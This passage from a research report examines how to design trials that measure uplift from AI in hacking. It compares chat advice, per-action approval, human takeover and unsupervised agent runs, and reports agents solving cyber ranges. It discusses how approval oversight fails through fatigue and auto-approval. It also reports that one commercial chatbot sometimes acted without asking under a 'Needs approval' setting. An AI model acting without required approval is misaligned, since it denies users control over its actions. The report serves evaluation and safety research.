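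Human input could also improve on what the agents did alone. The challenge author reviewed selected logs and found that players who pasted in only the challenge text did, at best, about as well as the agents. On a difficult hardware challenge, one team added its own questions and got further than any of the three agents whose logs the author examined. In another test, the developers of the proprietary agent gave it occasional human help on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two of them. The help may not explain the whole gain, because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed and the agent was getting another attempt.

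*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using the two programs from the reverse-engineering study. The researchers tested nine models as agents, running each five times on each program, and scored the write-ups for the same seven points. On both programs, they could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaged more than one point below the top human analysts. The agents were also much faster. But these models are much newer than the GPT-4o that assisted the human participants, so the study can't show how working with a person would have affected the agents' performance.

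### When a chatbot does more than advise

Unlike a plain chatbot, the assistant in the competition could decide for itself to search a library of hacking documents and use what it found in its answer. Players still ran the commands and submitted the flags, so the setup counts as chat-only advice with respect to the target. But a team that repeated the study with the same models and no library might get worse answers and see less delegation. The reverse-engineering plugin went further, since some of its functions changed names or added comments in the analyst's workspace.

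RAND's summary describes its treatment as access to "AI tools", and Sperisen and colleagues, who later saw an agent solve the same challenges, describe the models as "chatbots". Neither term specifies what the AI could do. Many chat products now search the web, read uploaded files and run code on the provider's computers. A participant could have such a product write a program, test it and correct its mistakes, and she could then run the finished version against the target server. She would still carry out every action on that server, but the model would have done much of the trial and error. A trial therefore needs explicit rules on files and code execution.

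Switching off those features would not solve the relay problem. In the same chat-only arm, one participant might ask the model to explain an error, work out what to try and write her own command, while another pastes in the challenge and copies each command without reading it. Both participants execute the commands themselves, as the definition of chat-only advice requires, but only the first does any planning. The second relays the model's commands to the server, more slowly than if the model had direct access.

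Participants who receive only chat advice can still run the chatbot's commands without thinking about them. Banning copy and paste would not prevent this, since they could type the commands just as mindlessly, and it would make the condition less like ordinary chatbot use. Researchers can at least record how often participants change or reject a suggested command and how long they take before running it. A second team could use these records to check whether its participants used the chatbot in the same way. The records would not show how much uplift comes from relaying commands, because participants choose for themselves when to stop reading. To measure that, a trial would have to randomly assign some people to relay every command unchanged and compare them with people who may use the advice as they like.

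## Agents that need approval for each action

An operator who pastes a chatbot's commands without reading them does little more than enter them. With per-action approval, the agent enters the commands itself, and the operator decides whether to allow each action.

Each time the agent proposes an action, the software shows it to the operator and waits for her to accept or reject it. In some versions, she can also edit the action or add a comment. If she accepts, the software runs the action and returns the output to the agent. If she rejects it, the software notifies the agent, which then proposes something else.

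Existing software offers several versions of this cycle. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for evaluating models, can ask a person to approve every tool call (a request by the model to use a tool). By default, the person can approve the call, reject it or terminate the run, but cannot modify the call, according to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a plain confirmation step and "return of control", which lets the operator change an action's details or add context before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

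### Settings that change the condition

A trial's rules have to define what counts as a single action, which could be one command, one tool call or a script containing many commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. An agent that needs to run 600 commands could ask for approval 600 times, or group the commands into 20 scripts and ask 20 times. If the agent is free to write scripts, it largely decides how closely the operator supervises it. Researchers can limit this by capping script length or showing the operator each script's full contents.

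Trial designers also have to decide which actions need no approval. UK AISI's *Approvers* describes policies in which a person approves only selected tool calls and the rest run immediately. If 450 of an agent's 600 actions only read information, exempting those actions means the operator sees only a quarter of the agent's work. Many products also let users create exemptions while the agent is working. Copilot CLI and Codex, two coding agents, let users approve an action once or grant permission for a whole session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. If a trial leaves the longer permissions available, participants can choose their own level of supervision instead of keeping the one they were assigned.

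The label on a setting may not match what the software does. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even under "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft because it had inferred permission from the user's request. Researchers who use a commercial product therefore need a log of the approval prompts that participants saw.

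When the operator doesn't answer a prompt, the software can wait, approve the action or refuse it. Waiting uses up session time whenever the operator is distracted. If the software approves the action after, say, 30 seconds, an operator who misses one prompt in ten lets 60 of the 600 actions run unread. Refusing is safer for the target, but the agent may then abandon a good plan because the operator was briefly away.

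Finally, a trial may or may not require operators to give a reason for each rejection. A bare refusal doesn't show the agent whether the command contained a mistake or the operator objected to the whole approach. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still within the boundary. A reason would help, but one like "wrong folder, try the other one" also directs the agent, which belongs to a different condition. Requiring reasons also makes rejecting slower than approving, which could push a tired operator towards approving. Having operators choose from a short list of fixed reasons would reduce both problems.

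### The cost in time

If an operator spends 12 seconds reviewing each of 600 proposals, the reviews take two hours, or a quarter of an eight-hour session.

How far this slows the attack depends on the speed of the agent. If the agent takes *a* seconds to prepare and run an action and the operator takes *r* seconds to review it, then the number of actions that fit into a session of *T* seconds is

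actions = T / (a + r).

If an agent takes 36 seconds per action and the operator takes 12 seconds to review it, 600 actions fit in an eight-hour session, compared with 800 without review. An agent that needs only 3 seconds per action would drop from 9,600 actions to 1,920. The same 12-second review will therefore remove a larger share of the actions in a trial with a faster model. An agent that would have finished in an hour without review may still finish within the limit, in which case the delay won't affect the success rate.

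### What the operator's rejections achieve

Reviewing helps only if the operator can tell mistakes from sound proposals. The following model is illustrative and its rates are invented. Suppose that 10% of the 600 proposals are mistakes, and that the operator rejects half of the mistakes and 5% of the sound proposals:

mistakes stopped = 0.5 × 60 = 30

sound actions refused = 0.05 × 540 = 27

Almost half of her 57 rejections are wrong, because the agent proposes nine sound actions for every mistake. She still improves the agent's work, since 5.5% of the actions that run are mistakes (30 of 543), compared with 10% of those proposed.

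That justifies two hours of reviewing only if the mistakes are serious enough. Suppose each mistake would waste five minutes, and each wrong refusal wastes one minute while the agent finds another way. The operator saves 150 minutes by stopping mistakes but loses 27 to wrong refusals and 120 to reviewing, so the session comes out three minutes ahead. If a better model made mistakes in only 5% of its proposals, the same operator would stop 15 of them, and the session would come out more than an hour behind. But a mistake that crashes the target could end the whole attempt, and preventing one of those might justify all the reviewing.

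If the operator rejects nothing and never ends the run early, her condition is an unsupervised run with delays.

### How people approve in practice

The largest body of data on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks users to approve each action but also lets them turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

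Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more intervention, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start. Either way, many users stop approving each action when the product lets them. Researchers who want to test per-action approval for eight hours have to disable auto-approval, which means testing a way of working that many experienced users would have abandoned.

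People may interrupt an agent to do things that are hard to do through an approval prompt, such as supplying context that a yes-or-no answer can't convey. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic had Claude categorize the interruptions.

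Approval also gets less practical as tasks become more complex. When other companies' software requested actions from Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as finding previously unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

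Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission prompts they receive, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone doesn't prove fatigue, since an operator should approve most actions from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. In the illustrative session of 600 proposals, it means 42 rejections. The same approval rate could come from an operator with perfect judgement, who stops 42 of the 60 mistakes, or from one who rejects at random, who stops about 4 mistakes and refuses 38 sound actions.

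Other evidence makes fatigue more likely to be part of the explanation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reviewed 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them the user had switched off approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which are among those 80, the prompts gave the user too little information about what the action would do. Because the review covers only incidents, it can't show how often auto-approval causes no problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect pressure to deliver work on time as well as fatigue. A hacking trial with a time limit would create the same pressure.

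Most of the people in these data were software developers, not attackers. Developers often refuse actions to protect their own files. Attackers have less reason to protect a target's files, though they may refuse actions that could get them caught. The figures show that constant approval is hard to sustain, but they can't be used to predict how often attackers would approve actions.

### Controlled studies of approval

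No published hacking trial appears to randomly assign people to approve each of an agent's actions. Aguirre and colleagues randomised access to AI, and Sperisen and colleagues compared agents with humans. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a member of the research team watched every agent session and could end it immediately, but only as a precaution against unsafe or out-of-scope activity. Monitoring a session this way is also much less work than approving hundreds of actions.

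*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the nearest controlled study, and it covers everyday errands. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the requests, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

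Approval rates varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, probably because it looked helpful, but only 7 to 12 approved each of the other six actions. The equivalent in a hacking trial is a mistaken command that looks like a sensible next step. A novice would find it harder to recognise such a command than an ordinary person would to recognise an unwanted purchase.

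Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts. In one, an AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful, although even the full 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In the other group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Yan treats that comparison as exploratory, and late in recruitment all new participants went into the rules group. The difference is still a reason to suspect that exempting some actions from approval affects how people treat the remaining prompts.

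The information in the approval prompt matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. Often the problem was visible only from earlier steps. In one example, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the request does not mention that the report contains raw invoice data the user wanted to withhold. Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions when they saw a plain prompt, 32.5% when they saw a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when they saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action. The difference between the log and the organised version could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues do not describe the assignment to prompts as random.

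Approving actions one at a time could fail in a similar way during a hacking exercise. Each command may be reasonable on its own even if the overall plan won't work, and an operator who sees only the next command has no clear reason to object at any step.

The table applies the rates from both studies to the earlier example of 600 proposals, 60 of them mistakes.

| Source of the rates | Mistakes stopped | Sound actions refused | Review time |
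|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rates | 30 | 27 | 2.0 hours |
| Simulated assistant, every action approved or denied | 36 | 32 | 1.3 hours |
| Plain prompt | 27 | 45 | 2.7 hours |
| Prompt with full log | 41 | 68 | 6.4 hours |
| Prompt organised around the consequence | 46 | 77 | 5.5 hours |

These are rough projections. An unrequested purchase differs from a technical mistake. Between 39% and 50% of the proposals in the two studies were bad, and people who see a bad proposal only one time in ten may watch less carefully. The review times in the last three rows are a median multiplied by 600, and operators who follow a single task would probably read faster than volunteers who had to understand a new scenario for each decision.

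Even so, the table shows why a more informative prompt may not make an attacker more successful. The prompt organised around consequences stops 19 more mistakes than the plain one, but it takes almost three more hours and leads to 32 more wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal again wastes one minute, the longer prompt beats the plain one only when a mistake wastes more than about 11 minutes.

Reviewing every action may not be the best use of an operator's time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should stop for a check if the aim is to finish correctly as soon as possible. Each check takes time, but a late check means a longer search for the first error and more work to redo. In one example, with five steps of varying reliability and equal time requirements, the fastest schedule after a check at step 1 is to check again at steps 2, 3 and 5,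 because a separate check at step 4 would take more time on average than it saved.

Zhou and colleagues tested intermediate checks with 48 people on simulated tasks. Participants finished 13.54% faster with these checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. None of the participants had to check every step, so the experiment didn't measure how much slower that would have been. The checks also came after the agent had acted. That works when the agent can redo a step, but checking a command after it has run can't prevent it from crashing a server, as approval beforehand could.

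Supervising an agent also takes attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they noticed less of it, because their attention narrowed. The supervision interface also increased their mental load. An operator busy with approval prompts might similarly miss a clue in the server's output that she would have seen if she had typed the commands herself.

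Researchers can test whether operators check an agent's work by planting mistakes in it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did this with a programming agent. Participants completed six tasks, two without a defect, two with an obvious one and two with a silent one. The study separately measured how thorough participants thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they fixed the defect. A hacking trial could plant wrong but harmless proposals and count how many the operator rejects. Planting them in the scored task would handicap the approval arm, so they fit better in a short practice task. Repeating that task at the end of the session would show whether eight hours of approval prompts had made the operator less careful.

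## Goal-level direction with human takeover

An operator can give the agent a goal and step in only when she sees a reason to, instead of approving each action. A session with the server and four-hour limit from the earlier example might go like this.

The operator tells the agent to recover the flag without touching any other machine. The agent makes a plan and starts. She watches its log for ten minutes and leaves the room. When she returns forty minutes later, the agent is still searching a folder of old backups and has found nothing, so she tells it to try the website instead. The agent later stops to ask for the name of the test account, which she copies from the organisers' briefing. Then it starts a program that opens a window it cannot click on. She pauses the agent, clicks through the window herself, saves the result in a file and hands the work back. The agent reads the file and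 finds the flag.

The operator can redirect the agent, changing what it does next but leaving it to do the work, or take over and do part of the work herself. She may do either at the agent's request or on her own initiative.

| | The agent asks for help | The operator volunteers help |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | She supplies the account name | She tells the agent to leave the backups |
| Takeover | She clicks through a window after the agent reports that it can't | She sees the agent struggling with the window and steps in |

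An agent can request help only if it recognises that it is stuck; otherwise the operator has to notice and volunteer it. Researchers can encourage requests with a single line in the agent's instructions. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026), people used an agent to reproduce published research, with instructions for it to stop and explain the problem after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. In one of 25 sessions, the agent still wasted a lot of time on a wrong path before it checked in and proposed an alternative, which worked.

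Agents may be poor judges of when they need help. In separate runs without a human partner, Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents after each task how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the tasks, but their average confidence was 32%, and none of them did better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence was low would interrupt its operator often, usually when it didn't need help.

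### What has to pass at a handover

An operator who takes over needs to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already tried, which files or settings it has changed, and whether anything is still running. A log of 300 commands contains most of this, but reading it could take longer than the step she wants to do herself. The agent can write her a summary, although the summary will probably repeat anything the agent has misunderstood about the problem.

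When the user hands control back, the agent needs a record of what she did and what happened. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that provides this record automatically. The agent shows each proposed step for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. If she pauses the agent, the software records her clicks and typing, and a language model translates them into the same set of actions the agent uses. The software adds these actions to the agent's history, so the agent can continue from where she stopped when she presses "resume". Without that record, it might repeat her step and overwrite her result.

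The equivalent in a hacking trial is a shared terminal that logs the commands and output of both the operator and the agent. If the software doesn't record the operator's commands, she has to write the agent a note explaining what she did, and the results will depend partly on how well participants write notes.

Some interfaces also let the operator influence the plan before the agent starts. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research tool for studying how people work with web agents, offers "co-planning" separately from "co-tasking", in which the operator and agent share the work. An operator who corrects the plan at the start may never need to take over, so a trial that allows co-planning tests more than takeover. Microsoft's studies of the tool with real users were qualitative, so they can show where people get confused but can't measure how much human help raises the success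 rate.

### The same permissions, very different sessions

Results can vary more under this condition than under the other three because the operator chooses whether and how often to intervene. With chat-only advice, nothing happens unless she acts, and with per-action approval, she has to answer every prompt. Under goal-level direction, she can follow the rules and never intervene, which makes the run effectively unsupervised, or she can intervene fifty times and possibly make most of the important decisions herself.

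Whether her interventions help depends on her skill. Let *p* be the chance that the agent would succeed alone, *r* the chance that the operator rescues a run that would have failed, and *s* the chance that she spoils a run that would have succeeded. Then

success = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

In a hypothetical example, an agent working alone succeeds in 50% of runs. A skilled operator who rescues 40% of the failing runs and spoils 5% of the successful ones raises the success rate to 67.5%. A novice who rescues 10% and spoils 15% lowers it from 50% to 47.5%.

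The benefit also depends on the agent, so a finding that human takeover helps may not hold for the next model. If a newer model succeeds alone in 90% of runs, the same skilled operator lowers the success rate to 89.5%, because there are few failing runs to rescue and many successful ones to spoil. A sensible operator would intervene less as the agent improved, which would reduce the damage.

The largest dataset on operator skill comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task. It also judged whether the session had succeeded and whether hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed the success. Novices achieved confirmed success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. The relative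 difference was larger in sessions that ran into trouble, where novices still achieved confirmed success in 4% and experts in 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad type of occupation. That removes some alternative explanations, but the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user. A session that goes badly could therefore make the user look less expert, which would exaggerate the effect of expertise on success.

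Expertise at the task mattered more than occupation. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. This suggests that a hacking trial should measure participants' security knowledge directly, since a professional programmer who has never attacked a system may be a novice at directing an attack.

### Why the number of interventions is an outcome

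Operators tend to intervene when the agent is in trouble, so sessions with many interventions were often going badly before anyone stepped in. Comparing them with sessions that had few interventions doesn't show the effect of intervening.

Suppose a trial has 100 sessions in this condition. In 60 of them the agent has no serious trouble, the operator leaves it alone, and it succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 40 the agent gets stuck and the operator always intervenes, which raises its success rate from 10% to 40%. Across all 100 sessions, intervening raises the success rate from 58% to 70%. But researchers who compare the sessions with and without interventions will find success rates of 40% and 90%, and might wrongly conclude that operators should not intervene.

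Excluding the sessions with interventions creates a different error. The remaining 60 sessions have a success rate of 90%, compared with 58% in an unsupervised arm with the same mix of easy and hard sessions as the full supervised arm. An operator who did nothing would therefore seem to have raised the success rate by 32 percentage points.

In the web experiment by Ou and colleagues, three members of the research team attempted 27 tasks on ordinary kinds of website, such as shops and forums, using agents based on a stronger and a weaker model. Without an agent, they succeeded in 89% of cases.

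| Model | Success alone | Success with a person | Interventions per task | Share of steps by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 0.73 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 81% | 1.15 | 47% |

Human help raised success with both models, by 47 and 77 points, as the rows of the table show. Between the models, more interventions went with less success because the weaker agent made more mistakes, which led to both more interventions and more failures.

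The Claude Code data are easy to misread in a similar way. Each instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and each instruction from an expert about twelve. Novices therefore gave more than twice as many instructions per action, and they succeeded about half as often. They may have given small instructions because they didn't know enough to specify a larger piece of work, so the data don't show that giving fewer instructions would have helped them. The bias can also run in the opposite direction if skilled operators intervene more, as Anthropic's earlier figures on interruptions suggest they sometimes do.

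Researchers can still compare everyone in the arm that was allowed to intervene with everyone in the arm that was not, whether or not they intervened. They should report the number of interventions as an outcome, alongside the success rate.

### Experiments with shared control

Nadgir and colleagues ran the closest thing to an uplift trial of this condition as part of a study of CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from a paper's code. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five with only ordinary web search, for a total of 50 attempts. The researchers randomised the assignment.

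The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the sessions with the agent (p = 0.002). Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the agent sessions did, so the true ratio is probably higher. The study measured time and did not check the results against independently verified answers. The participants had also helped design the experiment, so they knew its purpose.

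Once a person had started it, the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. In the other six, people helped by, for example, clarifying the task, making small suggestions or redirecting the agent after a major error. Participants were allowed to take part throughout, but most of the time the experiment compared a person without AI to an agent working alone. The experiment had no arm in which people were barred from helping the agent, so it can't separate the agent's contribution to the speed-up from the operator's.

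*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing two levels of supervision. The researchers recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Each student spent 40 minutes on a programming task with Copilot and 40 minutes on a task of the same type with OpenHands, an agent that could edit files and run code by itself. The researchers randomised the order. Students solved 60% of the tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02).

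Chen and colleagues picked benchmark tasks that existing agents had not solved. This is only weak evidence that the students contributed something, because the study had no arm in which the agent worked alone. The comparison also has the problem described earlier for chat-only advice, since the agent had tools that Copilot lacked. Students could choose among several models in Copilot, whereas the agent always used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

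Successful students spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's working time, the agent sessions took 27.9 minutes, so the students did not finish sooner. It is uncertain whether they saved effort, because Chen and colleagues counted only the periods between the agent stopping and the student's next instruction taking effect, which excluded time spent watching the agent work. To measure how much effort supervision takes, a hacking trial would have to record watching time as well.

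### What may not carry over to hacking

These experiments studied people who could already do much of the work. The team that tested CowPilot completed 89% of the web tasks without an agent, so they could usually take over from it. But in RAND's trial of chatbots, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI.

Operators can also tell more easily when an office task is going wrong than when a hacking task is. Ou and colleagues found that people often stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong, such as the "Customers" tab when it was looking for an order. In hacking, a failed attempt can mean that the whole idea is wrong or that only one detail needs changing. Both may produce the same error message, and an operator who guesses wrong could steer the agent away from the solution.

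People at work often help an AI agent by telling it things only they know, such as what a report is for or which version of a file is current. In a hacking trial, the goal is fixed and the researchers can give the agent the same briefing as the operator. If they do, most of what the operator can add is technical judgement, which a novice lacks.

Bad interventions can also be harder to undo in hacking than in programming. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but an operator who crashes the target may end the session unless the organisers reset it.

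All of this suggests that takeover by novices would help less in hacking than in the web experiment. However, an agent facing a difficult target may get stuck more often than one using a shop's website, which would give a capable operator more failures to correct.

### Whether a novice can take over at all

People who only monitor an automated system are slower to understand a failure and recover from it than people who take an active part. Automation researchers, including Endsley and Kiris (1995), call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People's attention drifts when they have nothing to do, and they usually understand a situation less well from watching someone else's decisions than from making their own. In Kaber and Endsley's box experiment, for example, some students were slow to regain control after a failure.

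Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs with AI agents. In the Copilot experiment, 55% of students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the overall preference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. But the experiment relied on students' own reports of their understanding. A direct test would make the agent fail and time how long students took to recover, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

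The usual remedy is to keep the operator more involved, which depends on her being able to do the job when she pays attention. A pilot who has lost track of the autopilot still knows how to fly, but a novice in a hacking trial may be unable to carry out the next step even after following every line of the agent's log.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how Schachner, an undergraduate, used an agent framework on five challenges from an Austrian national hacking competition and solved four. She had about six years' experience working with computer systems but none with hacking competitions. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, though as few as four answered for some challenges.

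On one challenge, the framework couldn't operate a debugging tool correctly, so she had to work out a value by hand. She took seven hours, compared with the survey average of 1.78. She was faster than average on two others, taking one hour compared with an average of 2.29, and four hours compared with 7.67. She had not solved the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts.

This is a single case, and the manual step was only one possible reason for the seven hours. The framework mostly ran Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are far weaker than current models, and a newer agent might have used the tool without help. The survey group wasn't a control group, because many of its members used AI in their own work. The case does show that a newcomer can sometimes complete a step that the agent fails at, though few novices in a typical trial would have six years of technical experience.

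The competition studied by Tang and colleagues shows in more detail what a successful rescue requires. The developers of the proprietary agent returned to the challenges it had failed and solved two of them with it. One involved a program that needed a graphical display, which the agent's machine lacked. On its first attempt, the agent had used up its budget trying to get the program to run. This time, a person experienced with that kind of challenge told it to stop and examine the program without running it. The person also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted the agent to look at more of the code.

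A novice could have supplied the file if the agent had named it. She might also have noticed that the agent was repeating the same steps, which takes patience more than knowledge of hacking. But she might not have been able to choose a better approach. The challenge writer who reviewed the logs for Tang and colleagues saw autonomous agents get stuck on hopeless ideas just as weaker players did. A novice with the same blind spot as the agent might keep agreeing with its approach until time ran out.

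A novice can help an agent by telling it to stop and try something else, even without knowing what it should try. This gives the agent a fresh attempt, and restarts can raise the success rate without any advice. Software could also trigger those restarts. If a trial found that novices improved an agent's results, the researchers would need to check whether an agent that restarted automatically just as often did equally well before crediting the novices with anything more than prompting restarts.

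## Unsupervised autonomous runs

If software can restart a stuck agent, the operator may have nothing to do after the agent starts. Unsupervised runs are designed to give the operator no role after the start, so researchers have to decide in advance everything she could otherwise decide during the run.

### What a run consists of

A run starts with a brief, which states the goal and whatever the agent is allowed to know about the target. The agents received only an objective on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built by December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. A brief that described the network would have made the task easier. *RangeFactory* (2026) varies the information in the brief, along with network size and attack depth, in tests of agents on 1,148 simulated networks.

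The agent may start outside the target's network or inside it, as though an earlier break-in had succeeded. Starting inside skips the first stages of the attack chain, so success is weaker evidence that the agent could carry out a complete attack.

The budget limits time, money or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the software condensed the record of each run as it grew so that the model could keep working from it.

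The token limit can determine the result. AISI found that raising it changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast that capability appears to improve. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved Zero Energy in every run, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of those runs would have counted as failures.

A stopping rule sets when a run ends, usually when the agent submits the right answer, gives up or uses up its budget. The rule should also specify what happens after a wrong answer, because the task is easier for an agent with unlimited guesses than for one whose run ends at the first wrong guess.

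The score can be a plain success or failure, or it can record progress. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. Counting steps reveals differences between agents that never finish, but an agent that completes half the steps has not necessarily done half the damage. If the valuable data is at the end of the chain, an attacker who stops in the middle may get nothing. *RangeFactory* reports that agents are substantially better at early break-ins than at continuing from one part of a network to the next.

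### The run as the unit of analysis

An uplift trial compares participants, but an unsupervised run has no participant for the AI to help, so the unit of analysis is the run. Twelve runs with the same model, tools, brief and target are twelve observations of one system, and their success rate measures what that system can do.

More runs make the estimated success rate more precise. With twelve successes in twelve runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate has a lower limit of about 74%. A hundred successes in a hundred runs would raise that limit to about 96%. But more runs cannot show how results would differ between people, because the people are the same in every run.

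Runs become evidence about uplift only with an assumption about who could launch them. Let *p* be the success rate of a run, *c* the success rate of people without AI, and *q* the share of people who could get hold of the agent, install it, give it a workable brief and then leave it alone. If everyone else does as well as they would have done without AI, and the people who can launch the agent would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate, then

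uplift = q(p − c).

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs, and people without AI succeed 5% of the time, as do people who have the agent but can't launch it. If nine people in ten could launch it, the uplift would be 76.5 percentage points. If only one in ten could, the uplift would be 8.5 points, even though the runs are identical.

### RAND's retest

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND reused the challenges from RAND's randomised trial of chatbots to test Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totalled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person provided minimal oversight to work around processes that had hung.

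Strictly speaking, these runs were supervised, because a person who deals with a hung process changes what the agent does next. An agent left alone might have waited until its budget ran out. But software could have done much the same job with a rule such as "end any process that has produced no output for ten minutes", and nobody would have called that human help if the researchers had built it into the agent from the start. A person does add some judgement, since a silent process may be slow rather than stuck, and ending a slow one loses useful work.

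A novice can restart a hung process, so this help barely matters when estimating what novices could do with Claude Code. It matters more for OpenAI's Critical threshold, part of which requires a model to work "without human intervention".

The retest used newer models than the original trial and ran them as agents. RAND's researchers also launched the agent themselves, while the trial's participants had to work out for themselves how to use the AI. Separating the effect of the newer models from the effect of the agent would require two more tests on the same challenges, one with the 2025 models running as agents and one with people using the 2026 models as chatbots.

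The runs were not all independent either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Real attackers might also benefit from a system that somebody else has broken into. But the later run started from a better position than its brief implied, so its recorded time and cost are lower than a fresh attempt would need. Resetting the target before every run would prevent this.

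Almost nobody in the original trial solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot, so *c* is close to zero. If the agent's success rate is close to 100%, the uplift is roughly *q*, the share of people who could launch it. Sperisen and colleagues describe these attacks as accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code. They concede that installation may daunt some non-technical people, but expect this barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help. That is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by giving novices a computer and an hour to get the agent running. Without a measurement of *q*, the retest shows that the agent can solve the challenges, but not how many new attackers it would enable.

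### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI has tested agents on longer attacks, including The Last Ones, a range that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts.

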